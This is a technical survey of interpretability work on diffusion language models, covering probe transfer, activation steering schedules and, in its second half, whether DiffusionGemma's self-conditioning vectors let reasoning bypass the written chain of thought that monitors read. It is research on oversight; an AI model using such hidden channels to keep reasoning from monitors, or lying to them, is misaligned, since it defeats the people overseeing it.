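Researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on Gemma 4's states for each of 56 concepts, such as whether a headline is clickbait, with up to 1,024 examples for most concepts. They then applied the probes to DiffusionGemma in both its causal and its bidirectional mode. They read the last token in every case. The probes largely transferred, as the Jacobian lens did.

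The measure was AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. AUC depends only on how the texts are ranked, so it would stay the same if the conversion had raised every score by the same amount, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would start raising false alarms. The two models' scores were nearly identical on one pair of clickbait examples, but the threshold would need checking on all 56 concepts.

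Probes trained and tested on DiffusionGemma in bidirectional mode scored somewhat higher than the others, perhaps because bidirectional attention organises the states better. The last token can attend to the whole text in either mode, so any benefit would have to come through the earlier tokens, whose states can reflect later text only in bidirectional mode. But DiffusionGemma has had more training than Gemma, which could raise the scores by itself. Comparing DiffusionGemma's two modes keeps the weights the same, though the extra training may have favoured bidirectional mode.

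The steering test used difference-in-means directions for 11 concepts, including happiness. While the model continued a neutral prompt, researchers added each direction to layers 9 to 19, once with a positive sign and once with a negative one. A judge saw the two texts in random order and had to pick the positively steered one. Directions from Gemma largely worked on DiffusionGemma too.

This shows that the directions still affect the output, which the probes alone could not show. But the test is lenient, because guessing is right half the time and the judge only has to notice a difference between outputs steered in opposite directions. The result is therefore little evidence of how strong the effect is or how good the text is. The researchers also added the direction at prompt positions, so the test does not show when to steer the answer itself.

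According to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*, DiffusionGemma uses the Gemma 4 backbone, which makes the transfer less surprising. Directions might also transfer from Qwen to Dream, but LLaDA has no autoregressive parent model to take them from.

### Thirty steps against one pass

Wang and colleagues compared steering in diffusion and autoregressive models directly, using single SAE features as directions. In the diffusion models, they added the feature at each of 30 denoising steps, at every position in Dream and only at masked positions in LLaDA. Their score combines two changes:

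$$S = C + 0.3\,P.$$

$C$ is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept, and $P$ is the relative fall in perplexity. If steering raises the concept score by 0.22 and perplexity by 26%, the result is 0.22 − 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.14.

| Layer | Qwen | Dream, Mask-SAE | Dream, Unmask-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
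| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream has the best overall score at every layer except 14, where Qwen beats both versions of Dream. At layers 1 and 5, however, steering strengthened the concept more in Qwen, with concept scores of 0.16 against at most 0.14 at layer 1 and 0.18 against at most 0.17 at layer 5. Dream scored higher overall at those layers only because its perplexity rose less. It has a clear advantage in control only at layers 23 and 27.

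LLaDA also scored higher than LLaMA at layer 26 (0.20 to 0.04) and at layer 1 (0.13 to −2.29). LLaMA's concept score at layer 1 rose slightly, by 0.08, so its perplexity must have increased about ninefold, and the gap at that layer mostly reflects damaged text.

Perplexity can also make steered text look more fluent than it is. Zhou and colleagues found that strongly steered LLaDA produces repetitive text with artificially low perplexity. Steering Dream with the Unmask-SAE at layer 27 lowered perplexity by 18%, which counts as an improvement in fluency. If Dream's steered text is repetitive too, its best score is partly due to repetition. The two models' SAEs also contain different features, so the averages cover different concepts.

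Injecting a feature at each of 30 denoising steps looks like an unfair advantage over a single left-to-right pass. Each text had 30 new tokens, so steering an autoregressive model with a cache changes 30 states in the answer, one per token. In Dream, steering changes all 30 positions at each of the 30 steps, or 30 × 30 = 900 states. In LLaDA, it changes only the positions that are still masked, which gives 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 states if the loop fills one token per step.

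These counts exaggerate the imbalance. Dream and LLaDA pass only tokens from one step to the next, so steering doesn't accumulate inside the network. The researcher steers each position once in the pass that fills it, as in an autoregressive model. An autoregressive model also attends to cached states that the researcher has already steered. Steering a diffusion model differs in that it also acts on positions the model has yet to fill and may change the decoding order.

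An example from Wang and colleagues also suggests that more injections do not mean a stronger effect. They steered Dream with a feature for words such as "upper", "lower" and "limit". With 10 steps, the text kept repeating limits and thresholds. With 30, it mentioned a lower bound and an upper limit once, and with 50 it mentioned only an upper limit, briefly. At 10 steps, the loop has to fill about three positions at a time, predicting each without knowing what the others will contain, so it may write the promoted word in several of them at once. This is a single example, and the number of steps affects fluency even without steering.

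Wang and colleagues matched text length and the range of steering strengths, but the same strength can disturb two models by different amounts. A fairer test would compare concept scores at the same loss of fluency, using a fluency measure that penalises repetition.

### When topic, sentiment and style take shape

If an attribute forms during only part of the denoising process, steering at every step wastes effort and may damage the text. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured when SAE features become active for three attributes: sports as a topic, positive sentiment, and style (formal for MDLM and SEDD, informal for LLaDA and Dream).

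They generated 5,000 texts per model and recorded the 20 features that best distinguish each attribute. A classifier then selected the texts that clearly had the attribute. For topic this left only 7% to 18% of them. They divided the denoising steps into eight equal blocks and calculated how much of the total growth in feature activity fell in each:

$$f_b = \frac{\max(0,\;\text{growth in block } b)}{\sum_{b'} \max(0,\;\text{growth in block } b')}.$$

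In the deepest layer studied, MDLM's topic features completed half of their growth by step 22 of 1,024, or 2% of the way through. Its sentiment features took until step 232, or 23%. SEDD's topic features also grew early, with 75% of the growth in the first block. In LLaDA, sentiment features grew earlier than topic features. About 72% of the sentiment growth came in the first block, while topic and style growth was more spread out, at 27% to 35%. In Dream, no features grew in the first six blocks, and all three attributes emerged in the last quarter.

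Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream starts late because of its autoregressive origins, but their settings offer a simpler explanation. Dream had 256 steps to write 64 positions, so an evenly paced loop would fill a quarter of a token in the first step. If the loop rounds this down, as in the Louvre example, it fills nothing until only 64 steps remain. The input would then be identical for the first 192 steps, exactly three-quarters of the total. Dream doesn't take the mask rate as a separate input, so its states could not change either, which would explain growth of exactly zero. Running Dream with 64 steps would show whether the delay persists.

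Growth in feature activity is also only a proxy for commitment to a topic, and again there are no texts on other topics for comparison. A more direct test would stop MDLM at step 22, finish the same partial text many times with different random choices, and count how often the topic stays the same. If the topic were already fixed at that step, nearly all the completions would share it.

The informal-style results are particularly fragile. Zhou and colleagues found only 263 informal reviews from which to learn those features. The resulting schedules for different numbers of blocks had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.47, compared with averages of 0.73 to 0.90 for sentiment, topic and formal style.

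### Where probes read best and where steering works best

Steering also requires a choice of layers. Zhou and colleagues tested whether probe accuracy can guide that choice. They trained sentiment probes on states averaged over all positions, with half of each text masked. They then steered sentiment in groups of three neighbouring layers and measured the swing, which is the change in the share of positive texts between the strongest steering in each direction. The probe column below gives the mean probe accuracy for each group.

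| Model | Layers | Average probe accuracy | Steering swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 5–7 | 83.3% | 74.2 points |
| MDLM | 7–9 | 84.4% | 70.3 points |
| MDLM | 8–10 | 84.4% | 62.1 points |
| MDLM | 9–11 | 84.3% | 59.8 points |
| SEDD | 5–7 | 79.9% | 38.8 points |
| SEDD | 8–10 | 82.1% | 90.8 points |

In MDLM, steering works best in the middle layers, while probe accuracy peaks slightly later, at layer 8. Zhou and colleagues explain that a change made in an earlier layer passes through more of the network, which can amplify it. But probe accuracy differs between layer groups by only about as much as the uncertainty in each measurement, which is nearly a percentage point because the probes used 2,000 texts. Probe accuracy is probably almost flat across these layers, so it is little help in choosing where to steer. None of the groups started before layer 5, so even earlier layers might work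 better.

SEDD has no such gap, since its later layers are better for both reading and steering. Because SEDD shares MDLM's architecture but has a different training objective, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the objective determines where steering works. LLaDA is a problem for this account because it has the same kind of objective as MDLM, yet steering works best at layer 26 of 32, close to layer 23, where its probes peak. The mild gap that Zhou and colleagues report in LLaDA is between layer 26 and layer 14, where the individual features are strongest. Wang and colleagues also got some of their best results in late layers of LLaDA and Dream, so model size may matter as much as the objective.

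The probes for the larger models reach 98%, but this score may be inflated. Each review appears three times in the data, with different words masked each time. If the cross-validation put copies of the same review in different folds, a probe could score well by matching a test review to a copy in its training data.

### Spending a fixed budget of steering

A simple model shows how much good timing could help. Let $\alpha_t$ be the steering strength at step $t$. The sensitivity $s_t$ is the gain in the attribute per unit of strength, and $c_t$ sets how fast the cost grows. The cost is the divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions. For small pushes,

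$$\text{effect} = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \qquad \text{cost} = \tfrac12\sum_t c_t\alpha_t^2.$$

Doubling the strength at one step doubles its effect but quadruples its cost. It therefore pays to spread the steering out, with more of it where the model is more sensitive. The best schedule makes $\alpha_t$ proportional to $s_t/c_t$. Zhou and colleagues prove that, at the same total cost, its effect exceeds that of uniform steering by a factor $\rho$, where

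$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sum_t s_t}\sqrt{\Big(\sum_t c_t\Big)\Big(\sum_t \frac{s_t^2}{c_t}\Big)}.$$

If all $T$ steps are equally costly, the costs cancel and the squared gain is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{T\sum_t s_t^2}{\left(\sum_t s_t\right)^2}.$$

Suppose four equally costly steps have sensitivities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1. Their squares add up to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, so the squared gain is 4 × 0.52 = 2.08. The best schedule therefore has √2.08 = 1.44 times the effect of uniform steering at the same cost, or the same effect at 48% of the cost.

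The table sets $c_t = 1$ and gives each schedule the same budget.

| Schedule | Strength at steps 1, 2, 3, 4 | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Best | 1.94, 0.28, 0.28, 0.28 | 2 | 1.44 |
| First step only | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.40 |
| Best schedule reversed | 0.28, 0.28, 0.28, 1.94 | 2 | 0.44 |

Steering only at the first step gives nearly all of the gain, so choosing the right steps matters much more than the exact weights. The reversed schedule has less than half the effect of uniform steering, so a badly timed schedule is worse than steering uniformly.

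In practice, nobody observes $s_t$ or $c_t$ directly. Zhou and colleagues assume that a model is most sensitive when the attribute's features are growing, and they set each block's strength in proportion to its share of the growth:

$$w_b = \frac{f_b}{\max_{b'} f_{b'}}.$$

The block with the most growth gets the full steering strength, and a block with no growth gets none. They call this adaptive steering and acknowledge that they can't verify the assumption behind it, so the case for it depends on how well it works.

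### Adaptive against uniform steering

At each step, Zhou and colleagues raise the 20 chosen SAE features in proportion to their average difference between the two kinds of text. The vector they add is a difference in means restricted to those features. They tested seven tasks on each model, three with a single attribute and four with combinations, and tried strengths from 1 to 20. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the most control while the text still met a minimum quality. The table averages the single-attribute tasks. Control is a classifier's average confidence that the text has the target attribute, and a language model rated fluency from 1 to 5.

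| Model | Control: none / uniform / adaptive | Fluency: none / uniform / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34% / 90% / 89% | 2.32 / 2.06 / 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33% / 98% / 89% | 2.23 / 2.00 / 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35% / 95% / 85% | 3.56 / 2.56 / 2.97 |
| Dream | 31% / 99% / 99% | 3.75 / 2.05 / 2.21 |

MDLM gives the clearest support for adaptive steering. Control is almost the same under both schedules, but perplexity is 60 with adaptive steering and 86 with uniform steering. Unsteered text has a perplexity of 46. In SEDD and LLaDA, adaptive steering keeps the text more fluent but loses 9 to 10 points of control, so these averages don't show which schedule is better.

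Zhou and colleagues also compared the schedules at the same strength setting, and adaptive steering had equal or better quality in 97.5% of comparisons. That is nearly guaranteed, because the setting fixes only the peak strength and the adaptive schedule uses less strength at the other steps. In the four-step example, at a peak strength of 1, adaptive weights would reduce quality by 0.53 and have 74% of the effect of uniform weights, which would reduce quality by 2.

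The comparison at equal control is more informative, and there adaptive steering had better quality in 82.2% of cases. At equal quality, it had more control in only 46.7% of cases. If adaptive steering offered a better trade-off throughout, it should win both comparisons. Ties may explain the discrepancy, since all the schedules can reach nearly 100% control on some tasks and a tie doesn't count as a win. Reporting the size of the differences, and the ties separately, would settle this.

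Part of the benefit comes from leaving some steps unsteered. Zhou and colleagues tested an on/off schedule that steers at full strength within the shortest run of blocks containing 80% of the growth and not at all elsewhere. At equal control, the on/off schedule gave better quality than uniform steering in 66.5% of comparisons, and adaptive steering gave better quality than the on/off schedule in 71.5%.

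Dream is the main exception. With each method at its own best strength, adaptive steering had significantly better quality than the runner-up in 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and all four clear failures were in Dream. If Dream's loop really fills nothing for the first 192 steps, steering during those steps cannot affect the text, so an adaptive schedule would have little to improve over uniform steering.

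To test their formula, Zhou and colleagues measured how concentrated each attribute's growth is:

$$\eta = 8\sum_b f_b^2.$$

The value of $\eta$ is 1 if growth is even across the eight blocks and 8 if it all occurs in one block. It equals $\rho^2$ when all steps are equally costly and sensitivity follows growth, so attributes with a higher $\eta$ should gain more from adaptive steering. The three attributes ranked exactly as predicted in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, and partly as predicted in Dream, with a combined p-value of 0.007.

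This test compares the schedules at the same peak strength. At that strength, a more concentrated schedule automatically disturbs the text less, so the higher quality would appear even if the timing were wrong. The result also depends on using perplexity for three models and fluency for LLaDA. With fluency for all four, the published figures give a p-value of about 0.056.

The values of $\eta$ also conflict with the growth profiles. If 72% of the growth in LLaDA's sentiment features falls in one block, $\eta$ must be at least 8 × 0.72² = 4.1, but the published value is 1.68, the lowest of LLaDA's three attributes. The profile comes from the deepest layer studied, and $\eta$ may come from another. In that case, whether the prediction succeeds could depend on the layer chosen.

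When several attributes are steered at once with the same strength, one can be overdone before another changes. In MDLM, sentiment needed about six times as much strength as topic under uniform steering. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by scaling down the steering of the easier attributes. *Learn and Steer*, a conference version of the study, reports that control over three attributes at once reached 93% in the best case, and was as much as 15 points above the strongest baseline. Averaged over the four combined tasks and without the rescaling, however, adaptive steering had 2.2 points more control than uniform steering in MDLM and 0.5 more in Dream, but 1.1 less in SEDD and 7.6 less in LLaDA. It did disturb the other attributes less. In MDLM, the largest unintended shift was 33 points, compared with 57 under uniform steering.

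Good timing may not require an SAE. In Dream, adding the plain difference-in-means vector at every step gave 96% control with a fluency of 2.96, well above the 2.21 of adaptive SAE steering. In LLaDA, the plain vector gave only 53% control, but the selected strength was 19 out of a maximum of 20 for all three attributes, so the steering may have been too weak. Zhou and colleagues applied their schedules only to SAE features. Applying them to the plain vector, over a wider range of strengths, would separate the benefit of timing from that of the features.

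## What passes between denoising steps, and whether the text records the reasoning

Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, without the access to internal states that probes and steering require, and they already search it for signs of cheating and other misbehaviour. This text is useful evidence in an autoregressive model because long computations have to pass through it in order. DiffusionGemma, unlike LLaDA and Dream, passes vectors as well as tokens from one denoising step to the next, so part of its reasoning might never appear as text.

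### Why long computations show up in the text

Within a forward pass, information can't return from a high layer to a low one. An autoregressive model can send information back to the first layer only by writing a token and processing it in the next pass. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than one pass can perform, the model must therefore write intermediate results in the text.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* turns this limit into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can perform without passing through a readable value. To count operations consistently, the measure treats the model as a circuit whose parts each take at most two inputs. Such a circuit adds eight numbers in three levels, by adding pairs, then pairs of sums, then the last two. In general, $n$ numbers take $\lceil\log_2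 n\rceil$ levels. If $f_v$ is the function that computes a readable value $v$ from the readable values before it, then

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_v\ \min_{C \text{ computes } f_v}\ (\text{longest path in } C).$$

The minimum covers only circuits $C$ of reasonable size, because an enormous lookup table could replace almost any computation with a shallow one.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the depth of a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ coordinates per vector and a text of $S$ tokens as

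$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

With 30 layers, 4,096 coordinates and 262,144 tokens, this gives a depth of 30 × (48 + 18 + 17) = 2,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only 30. Sending unreadable vectors through the whole network 48 times in a row would multiply the depth by 48, to about 119,500.

A low depth limits how much reasoning a model can do outside the text, but it doesn't guarantee that the text explains the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which are part of the state that produces the answer, from reasoning text, which is what those tokens mean in English. Training that rewards only the final answer favours whatever tokens help produce it, whether or not their English meaning describes the computation.

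### How DiffusionGemma writes

DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens. It first processes the prompt with causal attention and caches the result. It then fills a canvas with 256 random tokens from its vocabulary and repeats the following steps, which the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes in full.

1. The network receives the canvas, the cached prompt and one vector per position from the previous step. At the first step, these vectors are zero. Canvas positions attend to the prompt and to one another in both directions.
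2. The network produces a score for every vocabulary token at every position. Dividing the scores by a temperature, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the steps, makes the predictions sharper.
3. The sampler draws a candidate token at each position, keeps the candidates where the prediction is most certain and replaces all the others with new random tokens.
4. The model averages the token embeddings at each position, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and passes the result to the next step.

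Researchers call the last operation self-conditioning. If $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ and $e_v$ is its embedding, the vector is

$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\,e_v.$$

A small feed-forward network transforms $s_i$, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token currently at that position on the canvas.

The sampler measures certainty by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability. It sorts the positions from lowest entropy to highest and keeps each position if the entropies before it add up to at most 0.1. With five positions at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.40, it keeps the first four and rejects the fifth, because the first three add up to 0.09 and the first four add up to 0.17. The sampler repeats this selection from scratch at every step, so a position kept at one step can fail at the next and lose its token.

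Denoising stops after 48 steps, or earlier if the average entropy falls below 0.005 and the top predictions match those of the previous step. It takes about 12 steps on average. The model then reprocesses the finished canvas with causal attention, adds it to the cache and starts the next canvas. It never revises an earlier canvas.

The vectors matter most where the sampler rejects a token. Suppose the model is answering the question about the Louvre, and at one position it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "France" 0.2. If the sampler rejects that position, the canvas might contain "bicycle" there at the next step. LLaDA would then lose its prediction entirely, but DiffusionGemma's vector would still consist mostly of "Paris" and "France".

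Self-conditioning is older than DiffusionGemma. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) describes the usual training method, in which the model makes an estimate in one pass and receives it as an extra input in the next. For some examples, often half, the model receives zeros instead, as it will at the first step of generation. No gradient flows back into the pass that made the estimate, so training doesn't directly reward the model for hiding useful information in the estimate.

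### Two figures for opaque serial depth

DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth depends on whether a person can read these vectors. Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth in both cases for a context of 256,000 tokens and compared them with the autoregressive model that DiffusionGemma started from.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
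| DiffusionGemma, readable vectors | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable vectors, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

If the vectors are readable, each opaque chain ends after a single denoising step, and the ratio is 23,571 / 21,235 = 1.1. If they are unreadable, a chain can run through all the steps of a canvas, and the ratio is 608,016 / 21,235 = 28.6. The chain can't continue into the next canvas, because that canvas receives only the finished tokens.

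DiffusionGemma usually takes 12 to 16 steps, and 48 is the worst case. Its two depth figures are consistent with a fixed depth of 11,136 plus 12,435 per step. That would put the depth at about 160,000 for 12 steps and 210,000 for 16, or 8 to 10 times Gemma 4's figure.

These ratios are approximate. Both models are mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. The software that computed the bounds counts the sorting of tokens between those subnetworks, which inflates the bounds even though the sorting only makes the computation more efficient. Gemma 4 31B, which has no such subnetworks, has a bound of only 13,750. If the sorting were not counted, the ratio for unreadable vectors should be closer to the number of steps.

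Researchers disagree about what counts as readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* accepts weighted mixtures of tokens, as long as training still directs them towards natural language. But Sheffield and colleagues count a value as readable only if it comes from a set of tokens whose meanings the model learned by imitating human-made material, and only if later computation still treats it as that kind of material. An average of several embeddings fails this test because ordinary pretraining never includes one. They therefore place DiffusionGemma among the high-depth models and LLaDA and Dream among the low-depth ones.

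They want a rule that developers can apply before training a model. Engels and colleagues instead tested the trained model to see whether its vectors contain information that a reader of its text would miss.

### Cutting the vectors down to a few words

At every step and position, Engels and colleagues kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary. On programming, mathematics and science benchmarks, the modified model matched the original when they kept the eight most likely tokens. It also matched when they kept every token with a probability above 0.03, which is at most 33 tokens and usually far fewer.

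The retained tokens kept their exact probabilities, so the vectors could still carry information in those numbers that a list of words would omit. Rounding the probabilities coarsely and rerunning the benchmarks would show whether the exact values matter.

To find out what the retained tokens were, Engels and colleagues generated answers to 800 user prompts and compared each retained token with the finished text. A token counted as explained if it matched a final token within ten positions of its own, or was among the 50 nearest neighbours of such a token in Gemma 4 31B's embedding space. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even at the first steps. Many of the top eight tokens were unexplained, especially late in denoising, when one token has nearly all the probability and the other seven are close to arbitrary.

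The criterion is loose, since it covers 21 positions with about 51 acceptable tokens each, or up to 1,071 tokens. That is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, but it will often include commas, "the" and other tokens that fit almost any text. Matching the same tokens against an unrelated answer would give a baseline. The unexplained tokens matter even though they are few, because a reasoning step that never reaches the final text would be among them.

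Harsher cuts lowered performance, but a follow-up in August 2026 traced much of the loss to the sampler rather than to a need for the less probable words. With the vectors cut down, the model often repeated one token endlessly and never reached an answer. The researchers doubled the maximum number of steps to 96, raised the temperatures to between 1.0 and 0.5, and lowered the entropy limit from 0.1 to 0.02. These changes largely prevented the loops, and the model then performed well with only the top token at each position.

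This result supports the view that ordinary benchmark problems don't depend on hidden alternatives. It is less informative about the model's normal operation, because a lower entropy limit and more steps let the model write fewer tokens at a time, so the tokens could carry information that the vectors normally carry. That would still reassure someone monitoring the model, but only if developers used the slower settings.

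### When the second-ranked words matter

The same follow-up looked for tasks in which less probable words do affect the result. In one, DiffusionGemma had to choose a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It usually answered "G, J". Partway through denoising, the researchers added probability to another letter at the first position, while keeping G the most probable. This mainly affected the letter three places after the added one. Adding H, for instance, changed the second letter from J to K one step later, even though G was still the most probable first letter.

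The researchers also promoted several first letters at once, and the matching answers rose together more often than chance would predict. The model plausibly represents letters as points on a circle and shifts them by rotation. Rotation is linear, so rotating an average of several letters shifts them all together. The researchers found no significant effect when the task was to multiply a letter's position by three or to take an absolute value.

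The researchers inserted the alternatives in this experiment, but in a second task the model used an alternative of its own. When they asked for a sentence that is a palindrome word by word, the most probable text on the canvas was at first "All leaves fall when leaves fall all". The words of "All for one and one for all" started with almost no probability, became more probable over several steps and then replaced it. Removing their probability from the vectors partway through could prevent the switch.

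Cutting the vectors down to one token would therefore change what the model does in such cases. But the alternatives were ordinary words, and a monitor shown the top few at each position could have read them. The researchers found no case where the vectors supported a complex computation that nobody could read.

### Readable states, unclear steps

Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency (understanding each intermediate state) from algorithmic transparency (being able to reconstruct how the model got from one state to the next). *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* gives an example. If one denoising step produces "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader knows that the prediction changed but not why.

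In an autoregressive model, only earlier text can influence a token, which limits the possible explanations for it. When a token changes in a DiffusionGemma canvas, any of the other 255 positions could have caused the change, and several may have changed at the same step.

The order in which the model settles on its tokens gives some evidence about whether the text records the reasoning. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded when the sampler first accepted a token at each position in 600 generations. They correlated this order with the left-to-right order of the text, where 1 means strict left-to-right writing and 0 means no relation.

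| Task | Correlation with text order | Token pairs accepted at the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs | 0.60 | 19% |
| GSM8K mathematics | 0.51 | 28% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 11% |
| Factual questions | 0.46 | 50% |
| Code completion | 0.43 | 49% |
| JSON (structured data) | −0.04 | 72% |

DiffusionGemma tends to write from left to right, except in JSON, where the required format fixes much of the text in advance. But on most tasks the sampler accepted 13 to 26 tokens at a time, and the order within each batch is unknown.

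The sampler can also reject a position it has already accepted. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 such reversals. Only 220 of the 600 generations had none, and the correlations were similar in those 220. They describe rejected positions as masked, although DiffusionGemma fills them with random tokens.

### Deciding the length before the words

DiffusionGemma often predicts how long its answer will be before it predicts the words. Engels and colleagues asked it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first step, it gave the padding token a probability of nearly 100% at every position beyond about the 55th, while many of the words were still uncertain. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

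If $p_i$ is the probability of padding at position $i$, the expected length of the answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] = \sum_i (1-p_i).$$

With padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1 at five positions, the expected length is 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0 = 3.3 tokens. When Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences they asked for, this estimate tracked the final length closely after one denoising step and almost perfectly two steps later.

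Asaria and colleagues found that the same behaviour distorted a measurement. The sampler accepted the padding at the end of the canvas before the words, so the correlation between acceptance order and text order was about −0.9 until they excluded padding.

DiffusionGemma also generates code out of order. When asked for a Python function, it settled on the function's name and the markers around the code first, then the main loop, and then the variables and comments that come before the loop. The finished program doesn't show this order.

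### Correcting an answer after writing the reasoning

DiffusionGemma can change its answer as it fills in the reasoning that follows, whereas an autoregressive model asked to answer first must commit to its answer before writing any reasoning. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come before the reasoning. At step 4, its top prediction for the answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of the two endpoints, and changed the answer to 8 with much more confidence.

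They treat 9 as a mistake. Eight squares, those of 21 to 28, lie strictly between the two numbers, but including the endpoint 400, which is also a square, gives nine. The model may therefore have corrected a rough guess or decided to leave out the endpoint. Every state in this example is readable, but we can't tell from them which happened.

The technical report gives a similar example with the expression $7 \times (\sqrt{111+10} - 3) - 9^2$, which equals 56 − 81 = −25. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation and then added a correction. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −15 and then −25, finishing in five steps. Its final text is cleaner but less informative than Gemma 4's, which shows that the first answer was a guess. A reader of DiffusionGemma's text sees only a correct answer followed by reasoning that appears to explain it.

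Engels and colleagues also saw cases where the model kept an early answer even though its later reasoning led to a different one. This was common when the new answer would have had a different number of tokens, since every token after it would have had to move.

### One word in several places

At step 3, before the square-numbers answer reached 9, the model gave roughly equal probability to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and the most likely two-digit answer was 12. An extra digit would push the rest of the sentence one position to the right, so each later position held a mixture of two neighbouring words. At step 4, the model settled on a one-digit answer and the mixture disappeared. Engels and colleagues call this sequence smearing.

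In token smearing, a model spreads the probability of a single token over many positions before fixing where it goes. When DiffusionGemma wrote a function to check whether brackets are balanced, it smeared "bracket" over a long stretch of the function's description. It also smeared line breaks, but not the numbers in a Collatz sequence. Each of those numbers determines the next, so the model couldn't predict them far enough ahead to smear them.

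A list of the top words at each position reveals smearing but is hard to interpret, because it doesn't show which words belong together. If two neighbouring positions each have two likely words, there are four possible pairs. Engels and colleagues found smearing only in matters of spacing. They also looked for two complete answers with different meanings held at the same time and found no convincing example, although the palindrome in the August follow-up comes close.

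### A digit that disappears

In all the cases so far, the final text contains most of what a reader needs to understand the answer, but in one of Engels and colleagues' examples it lacks an essential part. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers, and to replace any 3 in the units place with "Gold". In the sequence 5, 8, 13, 21, for example, 13 becomes "1Gold", but the model still needs the value 13 to calculate 8 + 13 = 21.

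When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, filled in the later terms and then changed the 3 to "Gold". The digit served as a temporary note. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger autoregressive model, couldn't do the task without writing out its reasoning.

Engels and colleagues call the 3 causally necessary, but their evidence is the order of events. A direct test would be to change the 3 to another digit while it is on the canvas and check whether the later terms change to match. The method also sometimes fails, with "Gold" reaching second or third place but never replacing the digit.

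### What a monitor can learn from the finished text

These examples show what can happen in a canvas, but not how often it happens or how much it hampers a monitor. Engels and colleagues therefore compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on a public set of monitoring tests. In most of the tests, the researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint at the answer, and a second model, the monitor, has to detect its influence from the text. In others, the problem can only be solved with a known theorem, and the monitor has to find that theorem in the reasoning.

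The two models had similar scores, but the comparison covers only six of the twelve tests. It leaves out five because at least one of the models didn't respond enough to the change in the prompt. It leaves out another, which checks whether a model lies about having seen a missing image, because DiffusionGemma never did. The comparison therefore has no evidence about that kind of deception.

DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma in every test. Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, so this difference should have lowered DiffusionGemma's scores, which makes their similarity to Gemma's more impressive. Engels and colleagues couldn't match the lengths because neither model lets developers set the length of its reasoning.

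A second difference favours DiffusionGemma. Its answers to these tests ran over many canvases, which the model writes strictly in order. The technical report gives an average of 4,001 tokens per answer, or about 16 canvases, across seven benchmarks with reasoning turned on. The model can carry a result from one canvas to the next only by writing it down. The tests mostly measured reasoning across canvases, where DiffusionGemma resembles an autoregressive model. Reasoning that fits within one 256-token canvas could be much harder to monitor, and so could long reasoning in a model with a larger canvas.

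### Answers that settle before their reasoning

Monitoring also requires knowing whether the model used its written reasoning at all. *Thinking Diffusion* (2026) recorded when the final answer first appears in diffusion models that process both images and text. In one setting, the answer appeared before the seventh step in more than 30% of cases, and the models filled in the explanation afterwards. With more steps and longer outputs, the models tended to complete more of the reasoning before the answer appeared.

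An early answer suggests, but doesn't prove, that the written reasoning has no effect on the final answer. In DiffusionGemma, an early answer may still change, as the square-numbers example shows. It may also stay the same because the reasoning confirms it.

The August follow-up tested this directly by damaging the reasoning. The researchers replaced some of its tokens with random ones and held them fixed at every step. They then counted how often the answer changed, compared with runs in which they held the model's own reasoning fixed. The problems included trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic and chains of operations.

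On harder problems, the answer depended more on the reasoning and settled later. Answers that changed little when the reasoning was damaged had usually become certain before the reasoning did. Those that did change became certain only once the reasoning had settled. The timing of an answer might therefore help with monitoring, by indicating how far to trust the accompanying explanation.

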